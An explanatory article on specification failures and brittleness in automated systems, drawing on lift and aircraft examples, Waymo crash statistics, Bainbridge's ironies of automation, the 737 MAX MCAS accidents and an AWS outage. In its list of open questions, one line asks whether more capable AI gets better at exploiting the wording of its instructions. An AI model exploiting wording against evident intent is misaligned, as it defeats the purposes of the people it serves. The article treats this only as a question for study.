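# Specification failures and brittleness in automated systems

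## Specifications, intentions and the conditions a system was built for

Automation is the use of a machine or program to do a task that a person would otherwise do. Organisations often introduce it to eliminate human error, since people tire, skip steps and misread dials, while a machine does the same thing every time. But automated systems also fail, and two of their failures are quite unlike human slips. In a *specification failure*, the system follows its written instructions exactly, but the result is not what anyone intended. *Brittleness* is a sudden fall in performance when conditions reach or pass the limits of what the designers planned and tested for. Engineers, psychologists and computer scientists have argued for some forty years about how common these failures are and whether better methods or more capable machines can eliminate them.

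### From intention to behaviour

A lift illustrates the steps between what people want and a working machine. The people responsible for the lift have an *intention*, which is whatever they want the system to achieve, written down or not. In this case, they want residents to reach their floors safely and without a long wait. Somebody turns this into a *requirement*, which states the effect they want in the world, such as "when a person presses the button on a floor, the lift comes to that floor". A *specification* then states what the machine itself must do, precisely enough to build from or check against. A programmer writes a program to meet the specification, and the program runs on a particular computer, in a particular shaft, on a particular day.

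Requirement and specification sound like two words for one thing, and many engineers use them that way. The software engineer Michael Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, explained why it pays to keep them apart. The requirement is about the world, and the computer has contact with only a small part of the world. In his lift example it can switch the motor and read a sensor at each floor. It has no reading of the car's exact position, and none at all of the passenger who gives up waiting and walks off. So the specification can mention only switches and sensors, and facts about the lift and its shaft have to carry the rest. Jackson writes the relation like this:

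E, S ⊢ R

The requirement R follows logically from only the specification S and the facts about the environment, E. In one example, the sensor comes on when a rising lift car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car coasts another 8 inches after the motor stops. If the specification is "run the motor upwards until the sensor comes on, then switch it off", the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor and people can walk out.

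Errors can enter at every step. The requirement may leave out part of the intention. As worded above, it sets no time limit, so a lift that takes twenty minutes to answer each call fulfils it. The words may also be ambiguous. Jackson asks what an airline's software should count as a "flight", given that airlines cancel flights, merge them, and split them between two planes.

When a system meets its specification but not its requirement, the reason is usually a false belief about the world. If worn brakes let an elevator car coast 10 inches instead of the expected 8, it stops almost two inches too high and passengers trip, although the computer did everything in the specification. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, gives a simplified aircraft example, also from Jackson. Reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft after landing, should be available only while the aircraft is moving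 on the runway. The computer cannot sense that directly, but it can sense pulses from turning wheels, so the specification enables reverse thrust if and only if the pulses are on. This works as long as the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is rolling along the ground. In September 1993, a Lufthansa flight touched down very lightly on a wet runway in Warsaw. The flight computer did not detect the landing, the pilot could not engage reverse thrust, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway and caught fire, killing two people. Easterbrook describes this problem as a major cause of the accident, among several.

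Ordinary coding mistakes can make a program depart from its specification. Jackson gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose failures he attributes to fairly simple programming errors.

The last step, from program to behaviour in operation, is easy to forget because the program does not change. On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 suffered an upset while cruising at 35,000 feet, and 22 people sustained minor injuries. Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (Kammel and Philip, 2025) reported that about 6,000 jets might need a fix. The suspected mechanism is a single particle that changes one bit in a computer's memory or processor from 0 to 1 or the reverse. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) reports that Airbus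 traced the weakness to a recent software release and told airlines to go back to the previous one. The official investigation was still open in May 2026, and Daniels guesses that the new release lacked some cross-check between the redundant computers.

It isn't obvious which step failed there, because radiation strikes hardware but software can guard against the effects. Daniels once worked on landing-gear software for the larger A380 that kept three copies of every critical value, one with all its bits reversed, so that the program could detect and restore a corrupted copy. The European regulator had required some protection of this kind. Where no one requires it, a program can be correct as written and still misbehave, because its correctness depends on memory keeping the values it stores.

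### Verification and validation

*Verification* is checking that a system meets its specification, and *validation* is checking that the specification matches what people want. Even a very small program can pass one check and fail the other.

Suppose someone needs a program to sort a list of numbers and writes the specification "the output must be in increasing order". They write it as a *formal specification*, one in a mathematical or programming notation that a computer can check. A verifier, a program built for such checking, then proves that the code meets the specification for every possible input. The verifier could also prove this for a useless program that always returns an empty list, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) use this example in *claimcheck* to introduce a tool that looks for mismatches between a specification and what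 was intended.

The repair is to add that the output must contain the same items as the input. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026), a paper that proves sorting programs correct, states the full condition for a sorting function f and every list l:

permutation (f l) l ∧ IsSorted (f l)

The second half is the old specification. The first half holds only if every number occurs equally often in the output and the input. If the two lists only had to contain the same numbers, regardless of how often, a program could turn 2, 1, 2 into 1, 2 and pass. Together, the two halves rule out returning an empty list unless the input is empty, and they leave exactly one correct output for any list of plain numbers. If the program sorts people by age, however, the condition doesn't determine which of two thirty-year-olds comes first, and that order may matter to someone. It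 also doesn't limit how long the program may take.

Experts can miss gaps in a specification. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that the language model GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements two lists have in common. It required every item in the result to appear in both lists, and the result to contain no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an automated test later showed that returning an empty list would satisfy it, because it didn't require the program to return *all* the shared items. Replacing an "if" with an "if and only if" fixed the specification.

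A computer could find that hole, but people must ultimately judge whether a specification is right. Easterbrook says that checking a program against a precise specification is objective and a machine can do it, while validation is always subjective because people can disagree about what is true of the world or what they need. Lahiri likewise writes that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". Jackson's formula describes an intermediate check, whether meeting the specification ensures that the requirement is met, given the facts. Easterbrook counts this as verification too, and adds that engineers usually do it by hand, if they do it at all.

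### Three failures that people confuse

From the outside, most failures look the same: the machine did the wrong thing. The remedy depends on which of three things happened.

The program may violate its specification. For example, a phone alarm is supposed to ring at seven from Monday to Friday. The programmer takes day 1 of the week to be Monday, but the phone's calendar starts on Sunday, so the alarm rings from Sunday to Thursday and the owner oversleeps on Friday. Verification catches this kind of error, and the fix is to correct the program.

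A program can also meet a specification that is itself wrong. Lahiri points out that "remove duplicates" can mean keeping one copy of each item or removing every item that occurs more than once. If a couple merges their families' wedding lists and the specification follows the second reading, everyone whom both families named gets no invitation. More testing against the same specification will not reveal the mistake, because the program meets that specification.

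The remaining possibility is that the system meets conditions its specification did not cover. Jesse Newton of Arkansas had a Roomba robot vacuum that ran at 1:30 every night. One night, his puppy soiled the living-room rug shortly before the Roomba started. "And it found the poop," Newton wrote in a post that KTVU's *Dad's post about dog poop, Roomba vacuum goes viral* reproduces. The Roomba cleaned its usual route and spread the mess through the house.

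The boundaries between these failures shift as designers learn more and commit themselves to more. Gizmodo reported that a spokesman for the maker, iRobot, responded to Newton's story with "Quite honestly, we see this a lot". By then the condition was no longer unforeseen, and a vacuum cleaner for homes with pets that took no account of it arguably had a wrong specification. In 2021 iRobot promised to replace any unit of a new model that failed to avoid solid pet waste, according to One Foot Tsunami's *A Replacement Seems Like a Bare Minimum* (2021). If one of those machines runs over the waste, it fails to meet its specification.

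### Operating envelopes and open-ended tasks

Designers cope with the unforeseen partly by specifying when and where a system should run. The *operating envelope* is the range of conditions they designed and tested it for. The self-driving car industry calls this range the *operational design domain*, which can be very narrow. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that drives only inside one defined area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. According to Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, the maker must then demonstrate that the car is safe inside the envelope, detects when the conditions no longer hold, and at that point hands over to a driver or brings itself to a safe state.

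All this depends on listing the right conditions. Cameras can work badly in low, bright sunlight, but nobody will have tested for that if the sun's angle wasn't on the list. Hawkins reviews several published checklists of conditions and says their compilers would not call any of them complete. People's habits belong on the list too. Easterbrook imagines a password lock that works well in an office but fails entirely in a care home, where residents share their passwords because they can't remember them.

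A system that works only in a narrow range of conditions need not be brittle. A car that slows down as the rain gets heavier has limits, but its passengers have warning before it reaches them. David Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, borrows the idea of brittleness from materials that snap under stress and describes it as a rapid collapse of performance when events push a system past its boundaries. Its opposite, which he calls graceful extensibility, is the ability to stretch, as when a hospital emergency room facing a mass-casualty event changes how it works and draws on new resources. Woods argues that every system has such a boundary, because resources are finite and the world varies. He adds that the boundary moves and that the people in charge tend to be overconfident about where it lies.

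How much this matters depends on the task. A task is *open-ended* when nobody can list in advance the situations it will involve and the outcomes that would be acceptable. Sorting numbers is a closed task even though there are infinitely many lists to sort, because one line of logic covers them all and fixes the right answer for each. Keeping a family's floors clean is open-ended because, as iRobot's spokesman put it, "with animals anything can happen". Jackson makes the same point about the physical world in general, where any general statement may have an unlimited number of exceptions. Acceptable outcomes can be just as hard to list. The planners Rittel and Webber, quoted in Nautilus Institute's *Ten Criteria for Wicked Problems*, observed that some public policy problems have no list of possible solutions to choose from. Software developers now meet open-ended tasks daily. In *Building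 effective agents*, Willison quotes the AI company Anthropic, which advises using AI agents (programs that choose their own next steps) for problems where a developer cannot predict the number of steps or write out a fixed path.

### Five views and four questions

There are roughly five views of these failures. The one most optimistic about machines in general is that automation removes human error by taking tasks out of human hands. Others hold that automation moves the error to the designers, who must foresee everything, and to the supervisors, who must step in when the system fails, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983. Many computer scientists believe that a precise enough specification, with a proof that the program meets it, can secure the behaviour people intend. Others disagree, arguing that no formal specification can fully capture what people want, since so much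 of it depends on context and on exceptions that nobody can write out. The newest view is that general-purpose AI makes the problem fade, because a system with a broad grasp of language and the world can work out what people meant and act sensibly where nobody specified anything. In *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, Woods complains that people have made similar claims since 1987, playing down brittleness on the grounds that the next advance would end it.

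A person can consistently hold more than one of these. Automation might remove most errors and move some of the rest, for instance. The views part on four questions of fact:

- How often is the specification the part that is wrong, and how often the program or the hardware? Proofs that a program meets its specification are worth most if specifications are usually right.
- What happens when conditions fall outside those the designers expected? Systems might degrade slowly, stop safely or collapse.
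- Can people catch what the automation gets wrong? If they can, a flawed specification is a nuisance more often than a disaster.
- Does more capable AI follow the intention behind its instructions, or does it get better at exploiting their wording?

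## The view that automation removes human error

People who hold this view point to human limits. A driver going home from a night shift reacts more slowly than the same driver in the morning, and a nurse may read the fortieth label of the day less carefully than the first. Telling them to concentrate has a limited effect, while a machine works the same way at any hour. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body that published the piece, called driverless cars the safer drivers, at least on a limited scale. He pointed out that people can be sleepy, inattentive or impaired.

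Corrections also spread more easily through software. A driver who nearly hits a cyclist may look more carefully from then on, but every other driver, including each year's new ones, has to learn that lesson separately. When engineers correct a fault in a fleet's software, they correct it in every car. Automated cars should therefore keep improving, while human drivers stay roughly as they are.

This view does not require machines to be perfect. Jonathan Adkins, head of GHSA, the association of US state highway safety offices, complained in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect autonomous vehicles to be flawless while accepting human drivers' deadly record.

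### Where the 94% figure comes from

Supporters of the view often say that human error causes about 94% of road crashes, and that machines could therefore prevent nearly all of them. The figure comes from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Between 2005 and 2007, its researchers investigated 5,470 crashes at the scene, a sample weighted to represent about 2.2 million. For each crash they normally chose one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that led to the first impact. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015) assigned this reason to the driver in 94% of crashes, the vehicle in 2% and the road or weather in 2%, and listed it as unknown in the other 2%. The drivers' errors were mostly failures to notice something (41%) or bad decisions (33%), such as going too fast for the conditions.

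NHTSA warned in the same document that the critical reason is often only the last failure in a chain, and that readers should not treat it as the cause of the crash. If a driver with worn tyres takes a badly signposted bend too fast in the rain and hits a tree, the researcher records one reason, probably speed, though new tyres or a better sign might also have prevented the crash. The researchers also inspected the vehicles only from outside, so they would have missed most internal faults. One Maine resident nevertheless used the document to tell state legislators that drivers cause 94% of accidents and that no data suggest vehicle inspections make roads safer. Streetsblog USA (2020) complained that organisations, as well as the US Transportation Secretary, kept citing human error as the cause of crashes despite the warning.

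Other studies put the share at 95% or 99%, but they used different measures. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2013) lists a British study from 1980 that included pedestrians' errors and an American study from 2001 that counted any driver error that "caused or contributed to" the crash.

Even if drivers did cause 94% of crashes, a machine might not prevent that many. It can make errors of its own, and people driving other cars will still make theirs. The survey also covered only crashes that happened, so it did not count the times a driver noticed something odd and avoided a crash, which a machine would also have to do. But 94% is not an upper limit either, because a machine that slows down on ice might prevent some of the crashes that NHTSA attributed to the weather.

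### Harm removed and harm added

A better test is a sum:

net benefit = harm removed − harm added

The harm from each kind of accident is its rate multiplied by its severity. Suppose a bakery buys a slicing machine that prevents 100 cut fingers a year but severs a hand once every fifty years. If people think a lost hand is as bad as 1,000 cuts, the machine prevents 100 cuts a year and adds the equivalent of 20, so it is worth having. If it severed a hand every five years, it would add the equivalent of 200 cuts a year and do more harm than good, even though the bakery would still record far fewer accidents than before.

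For cars, comparing total crashes with and without automation is enough to judge its effect on safety. The total with automation already includes any crashes the automation causes, so there is no need to count the crashes it prevents and the crashes it adds separately. The comparison must be repeated for minor, serious and fatal crashes. Both totals must also cover the same sort of driving, which is the main difficulty.

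### Waymo's robotaxis

The best data come from Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project and now runs driverless taxis. By the end of June 2026, these had covered 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo estimates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same places would have had 55 more crashes causing serious injury or death, or about 58 compared with Waymo's 3. This is a reduction of 95%, a figure unrelated to NHTSA's 94%. For crashes with any reported injury, the figures are about 1,024 for human drivers and 183 for Waymo, a reduction of 82%. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

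The reduction is much larger for some types of crash than for others. These are the main types of injury crash:

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vehicle alone | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
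| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Front-to-rear crashes fall least because a car has limited control over the driver behind it. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the IIHS study that Harkey was describing, found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often per mile than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into Waymo's cars only 40% less often than into human-driven cars, and with 13 such crashes, that difference could be due to chance. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found the same pattern across all US operators. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car was hit from behind about eight times as often as it hit the vehicle ahead.

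Some robotaxis may invite these collisions by braking oddly. If that happened often enough to outweigh the crashes they avoid, other drivers should be hitting robotaxis more often than they hit human-driven cars, but Teoh and colleagues found no sign of that.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Nobody can observe what human drivers would have done on Waymo's trips, so the company estimates it. It starts with police crash records and total mileage in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two human drivers adds two vehicles to the human total, while a collision between a Waymo and a human driver adds only one to Waymo's. American crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so counting crashes would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

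Waymo then adjusts the human benchmark for where its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 5 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 1 in the suburbs, and a robotaxi company does 70% of its driving downtown and the rest in the suburbs. The human benchmark for that company is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8, even if most human driving in the city is suburban and the city average is 2.

The last adjustment is for crashes that are never reported to the police. Federal rules require Waymo to report any crash with an alleged injury, but NHTSA estimates that human drivers don't report 32% of their injury crashes. The adjustment therefore counts every 68 reported human injury crashes as 100. Without it, Waymo's advantage in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes the human drivers look slightly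 better than they were.

### How far the comparison holds

Quartz reports that critics want more independent evaluation because much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. Waymo must file the crash reports, and anyone can download the list and repeat the calculation, but it reports its mileage voluntarily. Waymo also relies on police reports to decide which injuries were serious and marks a case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time, so its count of three could rise.

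Teoh and colleagues used Waymo's mileage data but otherwise worked independently. They read the crash reports that all US operators had filed between July 2021 and December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 64 crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars, over about 50 million miles. That is 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers had in the same urban areas (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Injury crashes were 81% lower. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers.

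Waymo's estimated safety gain in San Francisco depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo's own benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, made no correction for unreported crashes, and got 1.27. Waymo reports a 90% improvement, but its current rate of 0.67 is only 47% below that lower benchmark. The 47% figure probably understates the improvement, because it compares Waymo crashes with any alleged injury against only the human crashes reported to police, and dense city streets against an area that includes suburbs. When Teoh and colleagues applied their police-report test to Waymo's crashes as well, they found 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The size of the gain there is therefore quite uncertain, although every version of the comparison favours Waymo.

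Peer-reviewed research has found similar results. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered Waymo's first 56.7 million miles and, as Jang notes, also found the largest reduction at intersections. Waymo still uses methods from many of the researchers' earlier papers, so the 2025 paper is more a check on the method than a separate source of data. Insurance claims provide more independent data. A study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers in general and 90% fewer than for people driving recent cars, so the newness of Waymo's vehicles explains little of the difference.

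Empty cars explain more of the difference in injuries. A robotaxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to injure, and Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 crashed Waymos were empty. Among the crashes that Jang compared, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, against 66% of those involving human drivers. Excluding empty cars raised the driverless figure to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about two fifths of the gap. Waymo answers that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with an airbag deployment fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. This is a good answer for crash rates. Empty cars also spare people injuries, provided that empty trips don't add too much traffic. If Waymo's rate is 82% lower, more than five robotaxi miles would have to replace each human mile before injury crashes rose.

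There is the least data on the worst crashes. Waymo had three serious crashes where one would expect 58, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Even if its underlying rate implied nine, the reduction would be about 85%. The evidence is weaker for deaths, which weigh most heavily in the overall assessment. The human drivers in the IIHS comparison had about one fatal crash per 45 million miles on these roads. At that rate one would expect only about six in all of Waymo's driving, and the company says it has too few miles to publish a separate fatality rate.

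Cars in a fleet share software faults as well as corrections. Waymo has avoided an estimated 55 serious crashes so far. A single bad update that caused as many before anyone stopped the cars would cancel that gain. Waymo's record includes no such event, but a record of separate, mostly minor crashes gives little basis for estimating how likely one is.

The results also cover only one company, on city streets. Other operators publish little or no mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. An operator can also choose a benchmark that makes it look safer than it is. Cruise, a competitor that stopped driverless operations in October 2023, compared its first million miles with human ride-hail drivers and put the human rate at one crash per 15,414 miles. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found several choices in that calculation that would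 have made the human drivers look worse than they were.

### Four generations of airliner

Commercial aviation has a much longer record. Airbus (2026), in *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents*, divides jets into four generations by their cockpit technology and gives ten-year average rates of fatal accidents:

| Generation | In service from | Main change | Fatal accidents per million flights |
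|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Dials and early autopilots | 2.45 (to 1981) |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilot and automatic throttle | 1.11 (to 2008) |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, flight computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 (to 2025) |
| 4 | 1988 | Computers between the pilot's controls and the aircraft, which stop it leaving safe limits | 0.04 (to 2025) |

Much else improved over those decades. Airbus itself credits regulation, training and safety culture along with technology. In the 1980s, airlines began routinely training crews to work as a team, so that a junior pilot would speak up about a captain's mistake. The first two rows also end long before the last two, so comparing them mixes the effect of the aircraft with the effect of other changes over time.

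Generations 3 and 4 are easier to compare because both rates cover the same ten years. Generation 4 jets had fewer than a third as many fatal accidents per flight. But they are also younger, and the airlines that can afford them may differ in other ways, such as maintenance. If the computers that keep an aircraft within safe limits are responsible for the lower rate, accidents in which pilots lose control should have fallen especially far, and they did. Over each generation's whole history, the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents is 91% lower in generation 4 than in generation 3, while the rate of fatal accidents from running off the runway is 60% lower. Airbus' *Accident Rates* also reports that generation 4 has had no fatal loss-of-control accident in the last decade.

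Airbus has an interest in the result, since its aircraft made 79% of generation 4 flights in 2025. Two of its classifications also lower the accident rate for generation 4, the newest. It leaves out the Boeing 787 crash that killed 260 people in India in June 2025, because investigators have not yet established the cause. The airline association IATA includes that crash, and newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026) gives IATA's total for the year as 8 fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights. Airbus counts 3 in 35.2 million. Airbus also puts the Boeing 737 MAX in generation 3, although automatic control software contributed to that model's two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. Counting all three crashes in generation 4 would still leave its rate well below 0.14.

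However, these aircraft all carry two pilots. The figures are good evidence that automation prevents errors when it works alongside a trained crew, but they do not show what would happen without one.

### Machines that check people

Some automation leaves the task with a person and steps in only when that person makes a mistake. Automatic emergency braking, for example, applies a car's brakes if the driver doesn't react to an obstacle. Waymo says such systems prevent about half of rear-end crashes, which it puts at about a quarter of all crashes. Automatic braking would therefore prevent roughly one crash in eight.

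Hospitals use bar codes in a similar way. Before giving a drug, a nurse scans the package and the patient's wristband, and the computer checks that the drug, dose and time are right for that patient. The bedside is a good place for this check because, according to *Efficiency and Usability of a Near Field Communication-Enabled Tablet for Medication Administration*, about a third of the harm that drugs do in hospital arises when staff administer them, and staff catch less than 2% of those cases before the patient has had the drug. The same paper cites research on bar-code scanning combined with an electronic medication record, in which errors other than wrong timing fell by 41% and potentially harmful errors fell by 51%. A count of errors alone would therefore understate the benefit. Errors in copying out prescriptions disappeared because nobody had to copy them any more.

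That last result is the strongest case for the view, since a person who no longer does a task can't get it wrong. Elsewhere the gain depends on how people use the machine. Most of the evidence on barcode scanning of medication comes from American hospitals, according to *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings*, and researchers know little about why scanning works where it does. In *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*, Van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2017) studied four Dutch hospitals because staff often find ways around the scanner. A nurse in a hurry might keep a spare copy of a patient's wristband on the drug trolley and scan that. The drug can then still go to the wrong patient, and the computer will record a successful check.

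## The view that automation moves error to designers and supervisors

People who hold this view agree that machines don't get tired, but argue that automating a task still leaves people in the system. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic statement of this argument. It deals mostly with industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

### Bainbridge's argument

A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will try to replace them. But designers make errors too, and Bainbridge writes that these errors can be a major source of trouble once a plant is running. She gives no figures. People who had collected some were reluctant to publish them, partly because investigators may disagree about where an error came from.

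Designers also automate only the tasks they know how to automate. The operator keeps the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Studies of process operators found that an experienced one brings a plant to a new setting in a few smooth steps, while a novice overshoots and swings back and forth around the target. Such skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who used to control the temperature of a chemical tank by hand may overshoot like a novice after a long time watching a computer do it.

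The operator also knows less about what the tank is doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over from a failing computer may have to act before getting that feel, and at a time when the job demands more skill than usual. Classroom teaching does little to help, because people forget knowledge they never use. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day were relying on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have that experience.

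Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Vigilance experiments have found that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

Checking the computer's decisions is harder still, and Bainbridge calls it an impossible task. If the computer reads fifty sensors and adjusts the heating every second, nobody can redo the calculation in time, so the operator can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable. But if the company bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the job, she may be unable to tell good decisions from bad ones.

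The argument has less force where stopping is cheap and safe, since the machine can then shut itself down. It also applies little to failures that unfold within a few seconds, because no human could respond in time. In those cases Bainbridge wants a reliable automatic response, and she thinks engineers should not build the plant if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Her argument matters most for systems such as aircraft, which can't stop in mid-air but may leave the crew a few minutes to act. A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel has no driver whose skills could fade, so more of the burden falls on its designers.

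### Cockpit modes and automation surprises

A *mode error* happens when someone operates a machine in a way that would be right for one setting while it is in another. Typing a password with caps lock on is a mode error. Modern autopilots have many more modes than a keyboard, and they can enter some of those modes without a direct command from the pilot.

David Woods and Nadine Sarter studied these problems through surveys, incident reports and flight simulations. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) lists questions that pilots ask about their aircraft, such as "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" Woods, Sarter and Charles Billings used the term *automation surprises* for cases in which automation does something its users did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. Surprises are most likely when the automation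 acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the crew has gaps in its understanding of how the automation works, and the displays give little indication of what it is doing or will do next.

Pilots generally discover the misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour, for example when it flies past the point where it should have started to descend. They have time to correct it at high altitude but may not near the ground. In April 1994 a China Airlines Airbus A300 was approaching Nagoya, Japan, when the first officer accidentally triggered the go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. The crew later switched on the autopilot without leaving that mode. The first officer pushed the control column forward to continue the descent while the autopilot adjusted the tail to raise the nose. The aircraft eventually pitched up steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264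 people. The journalist David Learmount reported for FlightGlobal that the flight recorders showed confusion and then panic.

Automation can also hide a growing problem by correcting for it. If ice builds up on one wing, an autopilot can hold the aircraft level until it reaches the limit of its authority. The crew then suddenly has to control an aircraft that has been getting harder to fly for some time. Bainbridge wanted computers to fail obviously rather than degrade gracefully, because a gradual decline warns people only if they can see it.

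Woods and Sarter found that most of these breakdowns had no significant consequences, because crews noticed and recovered. Pilots also learned to avoid modes that caused trouble. Their study is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but it gives no accident rate to compare with the errors that autopilots prevent.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push its nose up when the wings meet the air at a steep angle. Boeing's remedy included a function called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor measured too steep an angle. It operated only when pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. The pilots could counter it with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

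Two official reports explain how this went wrong: *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), and *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT. Boeing had assumed that if MCAS operated when it shouldn't, pilots would recognise the problem and start responding within three seconds. It expected them to use the switches to undo the movement and, if it continued, to follow a memorised procedure for a tail surface that moves by itself.

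Boeing simulated a false MCAS activation by moving the tail surface directly, so the test pilots saw none of the other warnings that a false sensor reading would set off in a real flight. The simulation moved the surface by at most 0.6 degrees, although the final version of MCAS could move it by 2.5 degrees at low speed. Engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and decided that they were no worse than one, because pilots would undo each. Boeing therefore rated the hazard "major", a grade that did not require the formal analyses best suited to revealing that MCAS depended on a single sensor.

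On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and his speed and altitude displays differed from the first officer's. MCAS then pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The captain countered it each time but didn't tell the first officer how much correction the aircraft needed. After the first officer took over, his corrections were too small. The force on the column reached 103 pounds, above the 75-pound limit that design rules set for short periods. All 189 people on board died.

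A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight. Both crews pulled back on the column within about three seconds, as Boeing had expected. The earlier crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem and cut power to the tail motor, but the accident crew never did. Boeing had left MCAS out of the manuals and training, so neither crew had read about it. All three of Woods and Sarter's conditions for an automation surprise were present.

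MCAS did what its designers had specified for a high sensor reading. In terms of Jackson's formula, the specification depended on false beliefs about the environment, which included the pilots. But the designers' errors were not the only cause of the accident. KNKT lists nine contributing factors, including a repair shop's miscalibration of the sensor, an incomplete maintenance log, and the crew's difficulty with checklists and communication.

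### One fault in every copy

Different people make different mistakes. If two inspectors each miss a crack one time in a thousand, and their misses are independent, both will miss it only one time in a million. If two computers run the same faulty program, both will miss the same crack, so the second adds no protection. The A320's vulnerability to solar radiation was a shared fault of this kind.

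MCAS was part of every 737 MAX. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sent airlines instructions for responding to a false sensor reading. Less than five months later, MCAS activated on an Ethiopian Airlines flight with a faulty sensor. Flight data suggest that the crew did cut power to the tail motor, but the nose was already trimmed too far down and they had to keep pulling on the column. Shortly before the plane crashed, the power apparently came back on and MCAS activated again. The crash killed 157 people.

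The MAX software had another widespread fault. Boeing meant it to warn pilots when the two angle sensors disagreed, but did not enable the alert correctly. According to KNKT, neither Boeing nor the FAA noticed before the aircraft entered service. Because of this ordinary departure from the specification, the crews and mechanics on the Lion Air flights lacked the message most likely to lead them to the faulty sensor.

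### When two automatic processes interfere

Automation can also fail because two programs, each with a sensible task, interfere with each other. On 19 October 2025, this disabled Amazon's database service DynamoDB in the company's Northern Virginia region. *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), by Amazon's cloud-computing division, AWS, describes the sequence of events.

Computers connect to DynamoDB by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's address directory. Amazon keeps hundreds of thousands of DNS records for the service and updates them automatically as machines join or fail. A program called the Planner writes successive plans for which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, put those plans into effect. They run independently in separate locations so updates can continue if one fails.

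That night one Enactor was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but it did not check again. By the time it reached the region's main address, a second Enactor had installed a much newer plan there, and the slow one overwrote it with its older plan. The second Enactor was then deleting plans many generations old, including the one that had just gone live, which left the directory entry empty.

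Computers could no longer find the database, and the damaged records blocked further automatic updates, so engineers had to repair the records by hand. Running three Enactors protected Amazon against the loss of one, but it also made this failure possible, because the failure required a race between Enactors.

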